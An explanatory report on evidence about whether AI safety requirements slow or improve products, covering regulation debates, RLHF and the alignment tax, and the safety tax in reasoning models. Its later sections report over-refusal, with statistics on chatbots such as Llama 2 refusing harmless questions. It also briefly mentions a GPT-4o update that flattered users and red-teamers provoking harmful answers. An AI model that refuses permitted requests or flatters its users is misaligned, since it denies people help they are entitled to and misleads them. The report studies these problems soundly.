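# Evidence on Whether Safety Requirements Slowed or Improved AI Products

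## What counts as a safety requirement, and how its effect can be measured

A safety requirement is a duty to test, limit, document or disclose something about an AI product for the sake of safety. Legislatures impose some of these duties, governments request others, and developers (the companies that build AI models and systems) adopt many without being asked. The products include chatbots, hiring software, driverless taxis and programs that read medical scans. Critics say these duties hold products back, while defenders say they improve them. Both claims are about cause and effect and are harder to test than they sound.

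The critics include the US government. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House executive order, President Donald Trump wrote that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", and complained that start-ups in particular struggle to follow a patchwork of 50 state regimes. Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a rule's short-run costs are its administration and the output that firms forgo, and that in the long run it keeps some products from ever appearing. Levine grants that not all regulation halts innovation, and Cato has more recently supported light rules. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, wants legislation that "addresses core concerns without sacrificing AI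 innovation".

Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, made the best-known statement of the rival claim when she told Stanford business students that "it's actually really good for business to be safe" (transcript in McDowell, 2026). Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from companies, which don't want a model that invents facts or behaves unpredictably. But Amodei also said that safety and business interests had lately become less aligned, and that "the tension is about time". Anthropic had held back its Mythos-class model, which customers wanted, because of its potential for cyber warfare. So both claims can be true of the same company in the same year. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) extends the defence from voluntary caution to law, arguing that well-designed rules often speed up development and that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do.

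This dispute does not divide industry from government. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow the development of the most capable models. OpenAI and xAI backed the proposal, while David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, was dismissive, according to White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*.

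### Kinds of requirement, kinds of outcome

Who imposes a requirement determines whether a developer can refuse it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety protocols, as eTrade for all explains. By contrast, an order Trump signed on June 2, 2026 only invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a federal security review before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House had postponed an earlier signing over worries about competitiveness, and that the final version cut the review window from 90 days to 30. The law firm Alston & Bird stresses that the order disclaims any authority to require licences or clearance. Even so, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), from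 the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider allowing for those 30 days in their release timelines, which suggests that a request can move a launch date without having the force of law.

Developers also set duties for themselves. Anthropic's decision on its Mythos-class model is an example, and training chatbots on human ratings of their answers began as one. Such duties can later become law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of a "speed limit" on using AI to build the next AI, and that Dario Amodei wants lawmakers to adopt a limit of this kind.

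Requirements also differ in what they demand, and here the burden varies a great deal:

- **Testing.** New York's Local Law 144 calls for bias audits of AI used in hiring.
- **Limits on use.** Under an Illinois law of 2019, employers need an applicant's consent before AI evaluates a first-round video interview.
- **Disclosure.** SB 53 is an example. Publishing a document takes staff time but need not delay a launch.
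- **Approval before sale.** China has required security assessments of generative AI since 2023. Here the release date depends on an official's calendar as well as the developer's.

Levine's objection is strongest against the last of these. If a developer needed new approval each time it changed a model or used it for a new task, it would have to wait again with every update.

A safety requirement can affect a product's release date, its availability (in which countries, to which customers, with which features), its price, the computing power it uses, its usefulness, and its rates of error and accident. It can improve some of these and worsen others. For example, a chatbot with a new safeguard might launch on time and give less dangerous help, but also refuse more harmless questions. Most research on regulation measures a more remote effect, "innovation", using research spending, patent counts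 or surveys. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, point out that each of these proxies is misleading in a different way. Research spending, for instance, may include the cost of compliance, so a burdensome rule could appear to increase innovation.

### How a requirement could slow a product

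The most obvious way a safety requirement can slow a product is through direct cost. Money and staff that go to assessments and paperwork don't go to the product, and since much of the expense is fixed, small firms are hit hardest. Abiri, who does not favor deregulation, concedes this and gives an example from banking. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, raised the sector's costs by over $50 billion a year. 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering mortgage products altogether.

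Review also delays products, and the delay matters more when the field moves faster. Abiri reports that opponents of review say AI capabilities double every six months. At that rate, a 30-day review takes about a sixth of the doubling period, and the 90-day version would have taken half. Whether the delay matters commercially depends on whether rivals face the same wait.

A rule can also delay a product when developers don't yet know what it requires. For example, Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) records that negotiators agreed in May 2026 to rework the European Union's AI Act less than two years after its adoption, in part because key standards and guidance were still unfinished. Developers planning a European launch before then had to guess how to comply.

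Finally, a rule may block a use outright or directly make the product worse. Trump claimed in his December order that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" may force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

### How a requirement could improve one

Mandatory testing can reveal faults before customers encounter them, when they are usually cheaper to fix. The requirement helps only if the developer would otherwise have missed the fault or shipped it anyway, which has to be checked case by case.

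Disclosure works by letting buyers compare error rates, which gives developers a reason to compete on them. It fails when the disclosures contain too little detail to compare. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* examined the summaries of training data that EU law requires from developers. It found 20 summaries missing and obvious gaps in those available. For example, most providers named Common Crawl, a huge, periodically updated archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody can tell which pages a model learned from.

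Trust is a harder benefit to measure, because the same statements may give a company a reputation both for care and for selling something hazardous. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers, but the same article suggests that constant talk of danger may be part of the company's problem.

The most ambitious argument is the Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter. In 1995 Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules prompt firms to innovate, and that these "innovation offsets" cover part of the cost of compliance or more than all of it. The dispute is over whether a rule still has a net cost, as the weaker version holds, or leaves firms with a net gain, as the stronger version does. The stronger version raises the question of why firms had not already made such profitable improvements.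 One possible answer is that managers overlook savings until a rule makes them look.

Abiri defends the stronger version, citing a meta-analysis by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb and the rise of Tesla under California's mandate for zero-emission cars. Tesla's rise supports that version less than it appears to, because it shows that a rule can open a market for a newcomer but not that the established carmakers subject to the rule ended up better off. A literature review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which Abiri also cites, found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can induce innovation in cleaner technologies. This fits the weaker version well and is some evidence against the fear that such rules cripple industries. How far any of these findings apply to software is unknown.

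### Is uncertainty worse than regulation?

Vinals Musquera and Brennen think both camps should focus on uncertainty about regulation instead of regulation itself. They read the research as showing that regulation has mixed effects on innovation, while uncertainty about it reliably discourages innovation. They reason that some investments can't be recovered, such as money spent building a product around one reading of a law when the regulator later adopts another. When the rules may change, a sensible firm therefore waits, even if the eventual rule would have been easy to meet. Small firms suffer more because they have less capacity to change course.

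Vinals Musquera and Brennen's most relevant evidence comes from medical devices. Firms that bring the first device of a new kind to US regulators spend about a third longer in the approval process than firms that follow, and the delay shrinks when regulators publish objective guidance. Novelty alone might explain a longer review, but it wouldn't explain why guidance shortens the delay. They add that Trump's December order, which sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws, may itself create the uncertainty that holds firms back.

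It is harder to show that uncertainty does *more* harm than regulation, because almost every new rule is unclear at first. Firms turned from radical to incremental products under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and the study that reports this shift suggests that doubt about how to comply may have been partly to blame. If so, nobody has cleanly separated the effect of the rule from the effect of not understanding it.

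A clear requirement can still do harm if it is set too early. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) gives the example of nuclear power. In the 1950s engineers were researching dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", so companies with light water designs knew they qualified. Safety rules came to favour the same few designs. Light water reactors became dominant worldwide, although even at the time experts did not consider them the most promising for efficiency or safety.

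Bryan and Teodoridis see the same danger in AI. The European Commission's original AI Act proposal of 2021 was over 100 pages long but never used the phrase "large language model", though these models now dominate the debate. They write that a regulator can restrict a technology in advance, withdraw it from the market afterwards, or make firms liable for the harm it does. Because regulators know so little early on, Bryan and Teodoridis prefer liability in most cases and would keep advance restrictions for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. They admit that too much liability can make firms experiment too little, while too little can lead them to race each other to market with unsafe products.

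Their argument is about designs that nobody pursued, so it is difficult to prove or refute. Levine tries to show the loss by comparing the US with Europe. The seven largest US technology firms are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and American start-ups drew 165% more venture capital in 2023. Levine calls European regulation "a key culprit". But Europe also has shallower capital markets, harsher bankruptcy rules and less flexible labour markets, as the legal scholar Anu Bradford has argued, and we can't tell from these totals how much each factor, including regulation, contributes to the gap.

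### The missing comparison

All these arguments lack the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same product without the requirement. Nobody observes it, and it is hard to reconstruct for several reasons.

Companies choose which reason for a delay they announce. A developer that is short of computing power, or whose product doesn't yet work well in German, may blame a regulator whose rules it wants changed. Another may say a product "isn't ready" when its lawyers are delaying it. Outsiders can only partly check such statements against dates and documents.

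Careful firms may also be stronger in other ways, so their success may not be due to a safety requirement. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision, and Abiri cites figures that firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But firms that get into such a scheme and finish it were probably stronger to begin with. An academic study of the same sandbox by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, which Abiri also cites, put the gain in funding at 15%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them suggests that selection can account for much of an apparent benefit. Studies of start-ups have a related flaw, because they leave out firms that a rule put out of business.

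Some comparisons are real but don't measure the effect of having a requirement. Abiri notes that the median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed and better funded the process. This is good evidence that approval can be made faster, but it compares slow approval with quick approval and doesn't show what would happen in a market with no approval at all.

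Voluntary measures present the most awkward problem, because they are the ones a firm expected to be worth their price. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives an economic model that makes this precise. Let $n_f$ be what the provider of an AI model would spend on safety if left alone, and $n_0$ the minimum that a law demands. The provider then spends

$$n^* = \max(n_0, n_f).$$

If the legal minimum is at or below what the provider would have spent anyway, the law changes nothing, and any later improvement in the product has some other cause. A higher minimum forces the provider to spend more to stay in the market, and a very strict one may drive it out. In the same model, the companies that build on the provider's system spend less on safety as the provider spends more, so studying either party alone would give the wrong total. We can therefore learn little about mandates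 from cheap, popular voluntary safeguards, because a mandate has an effect only when it requires more than firms would do voluntarily.

### Ranking the evidence

The list below ranks kinds of evidence roughly from strongest to weakest, by how well they substitute for the missing comparison. The strongest kinds tend to apply to the narrowest questions.

1. **Controlled experiment.** The researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. For *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), researchers gave small language models the same requests with and without an opening line that mentioned a supreme court. With it, one model's refusals of violence-related requests in German roughly quadrupled, while another model's stayed at zero.
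2. **Natural experiment.** A rule hits some firms harder than others, and researchers compare them. A study of 61 countries found that profits fell by an average of 8% and sales by 2% at firms heavily exposed to EU markets after the GDPR took effect.
3. **Dataset with judged causes.** Researchers collect every case they can find and decide what caused each. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 model releases, with causes that the researchers assign "tentatively" from public sources.
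4. **Survey.** In a poll by the British industry group Tech Nation, 43% of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Considering costs nothing, and the figure doesn't show how many left.
5. **Cost model.** An analyst multiplies assumed hours by assumed wages, often before the rule exists in its final form, as in the early estimates of what the EU AI Act would cost. The result is only as good as the assumptions.
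6. **Company statement.** IBM reports that adopting data-provenance standards cut the time it needs to clear third-party data by 58%. The company did the measuring itself, and it sells AI governance software.

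## Training chatbots on human feedback

The best-known example of safety research that improved a product is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, worked on RLHF for years before any chatbot depended on it. In 2017 they used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and in 2019 they began using it to train models to summarize text. OpenAI then applied it to GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, and named the result InstructGPT. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company's alignment research reached a product. In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for customers building on its models, and in November it released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way.

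GPT-3 needed the extra training because it had only learned to predict the next word of a web page, and the text that follows an instruction on a web page doesn't always carry it out. When researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) chose this prompt to illustrate their point, and they note in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that GPT-3 could manage such tasks if the user worded the request carefully enough.

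### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI, first wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts. Customers had submitted some of the prompts, and the contractors made up the rest. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. The resulting model is called the "imitation model" below.

Next, the contractors ranked answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor saw between four and nine answers and put them in order of preference. The researchers used the rankings to train a separate *reward model*, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, that estimates how much a rater would like the answer. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, so four answers give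 six comparisons and nine give 36. The reward model learns by minimising

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(s_w - s_l),$$

where $s_w$ is its score for the answer that the rater preferred in a pair, $s_l$ is its score for the other answer, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the loss for one ranking, and training averages it over all of them. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to what the rater actually chose.

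For example, suppose a rater ranks four answers A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 1.5 and 0. The model puts B and C in the wrong order. For A and B the difference is 1, the probability is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. For B and C the difference is −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38 and a loss of 0.97. The average loss over all six pairs is 0.40. If training raises B's score to 1.5 and lowers C's to 1, the average falls to 0.32.

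Finally came reinforcement learning. The model answered customers' prompts (about 31,000 of them), the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. But a reward model only approximates what people like, and a model that chases its scores too hard may find answers that score well without being good. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the imitation model. The full objective, which training maximises, is

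$$E_{(x,y)\sim \pi^{\text{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right].$$

Here $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the imitation model. With $\beta$ at its default of 0.02, the formula subtracts $0.02 \times \log 100$, or about 0.09, from the reward for an answer that has become 100 times as likely as it was in the imitation model. Raters liked the results best when $\beta$ was around 0.01 to 0.02, and gave poor marks when there was no penalty or when $\beta$ was 2. The last term, with weight $\gamma$, rewards the model for still predicting text from GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI added it to counter the alignment tax,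 a side effect of the rest of the formula.

### The test against GPT-3

OpenAI then asked contractors to compare answers from the new models with answers from GPT-3. The prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Nearly half of customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, and most of the others were questions, brainstorming or chat.

The raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the raters chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that helped it follow instructions.

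To check whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the people who graded it, OpenAI hired a second group of contractors who had produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which should have favoured the older model. However, every rater worked for OpenAI, most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they were judging other people's requests. Raters agreed only about 73% of the time. These weaknesses can't account for all of an 85% preference, but the preference doesn't show how much more customers would have paid for InstructGPT.

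The safety results were more mixed. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, Ouyang and colleagues first reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the NeurIPS version, they wrote only "more often" and thanked two of the test's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gain. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse on this test than a GPT-3 of the same size.

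When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for a biased answer, InstructGPT, which followed instructions better, was more toxic than GPT-3. It also did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. These results are roughly what we should expect, because OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first during training and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

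Training InstructGPT took much less computation than training GPT-3. GPT-3's pretraining, the initial training on web text, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second, sustained for a day.) For the largest model, the imitation step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the final InstructGPT took 60, less than 2% of the pretraining figure. Ouyang and colleagues add that the whole effort, including data collection and experimental runs, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had. Developing RLHF also doesn't seem to have kept any product from customers, since GPT-3 was already on sale and an early InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations, joined it in January 2021.

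### The alignment tax

RLHF also made GPT-3 worse at some tasks. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after it. A positive number is a loss, and a negative one means that the model improved.

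OpenAI noticed the tax mainly on four tests: SQuAD (answering questions about a passage), DROP (answering questions that require counting or arithmetic on a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a text), and translation from French to English. The table gives the scores, out of 100, that Ouyang and colleagues report for the 175-billion-parameter models. "With examples" means the prompt contained a few solved cases.

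| Test | GPT-3 | After plain RLHF | After RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuAD, without | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag, without | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
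| French to English, without | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

With examples in the prompt, plain RLHF lowered the model's scores by 18 points on SQuAD and 13 in translation. Mixing in GPT-3's original training text recovered all of the SQuAD loss and about three-quarters of the translation loss, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. In experiments on the smallest model, strengthening the penalty for drifting did not restore the scores, even at 100 times the usual $\beta$. The model apparently needs continued training on the original text, which doubled the training time of the reinforcement step.

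When prompts included no examples, the repair was less complete, and InstructGPT still scored little more than half as much as GPT-3 on DROP. The imitation model had already fallen to 15.8, so most of the loss probably came from copying the contractors' demonstrations rather than from reinforcement learning. The phrase "minimal performance regressions" in the paper's abstract fits most of the results in the table, but not this DROP score.

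Customers may not have noticed, because classification and question answering made up only about 18% of their use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

### Larger models gained

In April 2022, Anthropic researchers reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) that the effect of RLHF on a model's abilities depended on the model's size. They applied RLHF to models of several sizes and tested them on general knowledge, reading and common sense. Small models got worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and stayed level when it did, with the exception of one trivia test. RLHF also improved the larger models' Python programming, even though the human feedback contained hardly any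 code. The researchers' answer to whether such training harms the abilities of large models was "an almost-categorical no".

They also cautioned that model size may not be the whole explanation. Raters had given their feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data suited large models better than small ones.

Anthropic trained its models to be both helpful and harmless, and collected feedback on each separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for assistance and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful answer, so that researchers could explore its weaknesses. The two goals conflicted, and a reward model trained on only one kind of feedback did much worse than chance at predicting the other. The conflict affected larger models less. When the researchers gave harmlessness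 ten times the weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

An early version of the model was more harmless than helpful, because flat refusals are easy to learn. Training on more requests for help partly corrected this. Making the model harmless could therefore still make it less useful, even where RLHF raised exam scores.

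### Reasoning models brought the tax back

Developers have since replaced GPT-3 and its contemporaries. By 2025 the most capable models were *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Safety training damaged these models much more than it had damaged the large models of 2022.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started from s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that other researchers had made by giving an ordinary chat model further training. That training had raised its average score on three tests of mathematics and science from 40.8% to 63.4%. It had also made the model less safe: asked 1,000 harmful questions, it gave harmful answers to 60.4% of them, up from 16.7%. To restore its safety, Huang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. The outcome depended on the kind of refusal:

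- **Short, fixed refusals.** Harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but average accuracy fell by 30.91 points, to a level below that of the original chat model.
- **Refusals with a long chain of reasoning.** Accuracy fell by only 7.09 points, but 30.8% of the answers were still harmful.

Two other reasoning models also lost accuracy. After training on the longer refusals, one lost eight points on a science test and became no safer.

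The short-refusal training was harsh, using only refusals and taking about ten minutes on eight chips. Huang and colleagues call their procedure a simplified version of how developers work. DeepSeek, whose R1 model inspired the procedure, described a final stage that trained R1 to be helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. One of the three tests has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 13.3% on that test amounts to eight fewer correct answers. The experiment shows that careless safety training can severely weaken a model's reasoning, but it leaves open whether careful training must weaken it at all.

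Much of the damage seems to come from training a model to imitate wording that isn't its own. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on short refusals, and its average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When they had the model rephrase the refusals in its own words before training, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, about three-quarters less of a loss. The safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% without rephrasing. This fits what Bai and colleagues suspected about feedback collected from large models. But with another training set, STAR-1, rephrasing recovered only 3.4 of 17 lost points, so mismatched wording can't be the only cause. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests, which suggests that the usual thousand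 may be more than necessary.

Other methods limit what safety training can change. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) keeps the model's parameters fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. This made models about as safe as training all the parameters did and kept their reasoning close to its earlier level.

A third approach, gradient projection, works at each step of training. The safety data push the parameters in one direction, $g_s$, and the reasoning data push them in another, $g_r$. When the two conflict, the method removes the part of the safety push that works against reasoning:

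$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

For example, if a model has only two parameters, with $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-1, 2)$, then the product $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is −1 and the corrected push is $(0, 2)$. This still moves the model towards safety but no longer moves it away from reasoning.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) combined this projection with joint training on safety, mathematics and code. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the general average, which covers mathematics, coding and knowledge, fell from 65.5 to 64.8. On a model twice the size, the general average rose slightly. On the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, the score on a standard knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The projection contributed modestly, since the 7-billion-parameter model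 lost about two points in mathematics without it.

By these scores the tax has almost gone, but they don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter model that achieved them refused 48% of harmless prompts in tests of over-refusal, up from 5% before the training. Extra training on harmless requests reduced the rate only to 22%.

Estimates of the tax also vary with how researchers measure it. Xie and colleagues found that STAR-1 lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 17 points, while Sun and colleagues, who used a different model and different tests, found a drop of only four. The choice of safety method matters at least as much. With the method in *SafeSteer* (2026), one model's general score fell from 71.68 to 71.39, while a rival method nearly halved the scores of two other models. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes safety gains that left general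 reasoning intact.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defined the safety tax as a loss that such training "will inevitably" cause. Evidence from 2026 better fits a later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which advises researchers to measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. A careful developer can now keep the loss in reasoning small, at least on open models like these.

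### A choice, not a mandate

RLHF is good evidence that safety research can improve a product, but much weaker evidence about safety requirements, because nobody required it. OpenAI was free to drop the method if raters had disliked the results or if it had hurt the model's performance on other tasks too much.

Selection makes the problem worse, because the safety techniques in commercial use will mostly be those with a low alignment tax, even if the typical technique has a high one. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption", which is why they worked hard to lower theirs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes the same point about newer methods and counts the difficulty of implementing a technique as part of its tax.

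RLHF has also been used to train models to be both helpful and harmless, and buyers mainly noticed the helpfulness. Bai and colleagues point out that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers trained some models on feedback about helpfulness alone and others on feedback about both. The helpfulness-only models are far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour, but a company that cared only about following instructions could have stopped at helpfulness training. Bai and colleagues argued that aligned models are easier to deploy. That is plausible for a bank's customer service, for example, but they measured crowdworkers' preferences, not sales. Training for approval can also make a model flatter its users, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

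Defenders of safety research reasonably reply that nobody would have done this work for product reasons alone. The 2017 experiments were not aimed at a product. Researchers valued RLHF partly as a building block for controlling future AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI pursued it for several years before a customer benefited. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that companies routinely adjust models with human data, but say the companies do so to suit a particular use, not to make general-purpose models do what people intend.

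We can test this reply a little, because other researchers were teaching models to follow instructions in another way. The FLAN and T0 datasets rewrote standard academic language tasks as instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on each dataset, and raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. But the imitation model also beat both, without any reinforcement learning. Much of the advantage therefore came from demonstrations on the kinds of tasks customers wanted done, which any company with customers could have collected. Comparing InstructGPT with the imitation model is a better measure of what the rankings and the reward model contributed, and InstructGPT won that comparison about 73% of the time.

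This large gain came from the part of the method that alignment researchers had developed. Without those researchers, customers would probably still have had chatbots that followed instructions, though worse ones at first. Once such chatbots were selling, rival companies would have had a strong incentive to look for the missing step. The safety motive probably made good chatbots arrive sooner, but they would probably have arrived eventually without it.

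## Blocking dangerous requests, and the harmless ones blocked with them

A chatbot trained to refuse requests for bomb recipes may also refuse the many harmless questions that resemble them, which is called over-refusal. The customer loses an answer and nobody becomes safer, so over-refusal is the plainest way a safety requirement can make a chatbot worse. It is also easier to measure than most of the harms that critics of regulation describe, because researchers can ask a model harmless questions and count the refusals.

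### Over-refusal in 2023

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) created *XSTest* to check whether models refuse harmless requests. They wrote 250 harmless questions that share words with dangerous ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" They added 200 unsafe questions so that a model couldn't score well just by answering everything, and they judged the answers by hand.

The largest version of Llama 2, an open model that Meta had released that July, refused 38% of the harmless questions outright when run with Meta's standing instructions. It partly refused another 21.6%, for example by objecting to a question about killing time at an airport and then answering it. Of the 25 questions that mentioned violence in a harmless setting, such as a video game, it refused 24 outright. Without the instructions, the same model refused 14% of the harmless questions outright and 15.6% in part, so the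 instructions accounted for nearly two-thirds of the outright refusals. Meta dropped the instructions after this and other criticism.

GPT-4 refused 6.4% of the harmless questions outright, most of them about the private details of fictional characters, and it refused all but one of the unsafe questions. A small model from Mistral refused only 0.8% of the harmless questions outright, but it complied with even the most unsafe ones. Adding safety instructions raised its outright refusals of harmless questions to 9.6%. Safety therefore made the Mistral model somewhat less useful, but GPT-4 refused nearly all the unsafe questions and still refused far fewer harmless ones than Llama 2.

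Röttger and colleagues blame the refusals on oversensitivity to particular words. They chose their questions to be confusing, so Llama 2 must have refused much less than 38% of ordinary requests.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Training a model to refuse can also leave it too permissive. OpenAI's o3 model gave a full technical answer to one question about igniting fireworks and flatly refused another that asked for the same information. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to show how a model can fail when it must guess the user's intentions from the request. Guessing is hardest for *dual-use* requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose and are common in biology and computer security.

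For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to consider whether its answer would be safe. During reinforcement learning, each answer to a safety-related prompt receives a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s.$$

Suppose a user asks a dual-use question. A flat refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it might score $s = 1$ and $h = 0.1$ and earn 0.1. Complete dangerous instructions, with $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, earn nothing. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score $s = 1$ and $h = 0.6$ and earn 0.6, so training pushes the model towards it. A refusal also scores higher on helpfulness if it includes an explanation and suggests alternatives.

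OpenAI tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, with the same design, data and amount of safety training, and changing only the kind of safety training. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour taken from real ChatGPT use. They rated 90% of answers safe for the new version, trained with the method, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other more helpful in 30%; the rest were ties. The share of answers they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for the new version.

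The products OpenAI sold showed a similar pattern. Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe and 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful 56% of the time and o3 32% of the time. This is weaker evidence about the method because GPT-5 was more capable in many other ways.

An automated grader scored the helpfulness of answers to about 9,000 prompts on a four-point scale. In the controlled experiment, scores rose by more than a point for malicious prompts but only slightly for harmless and dual-use ones. A flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so much of the gain on malicious prompts may come from more courteous refusals to people the model shouldn't help anyway. The biology results were more encouraging. On 620 prompts that touched on biological weapons or only appeared to, the new version was as safe as the other and about half a point more helpful.

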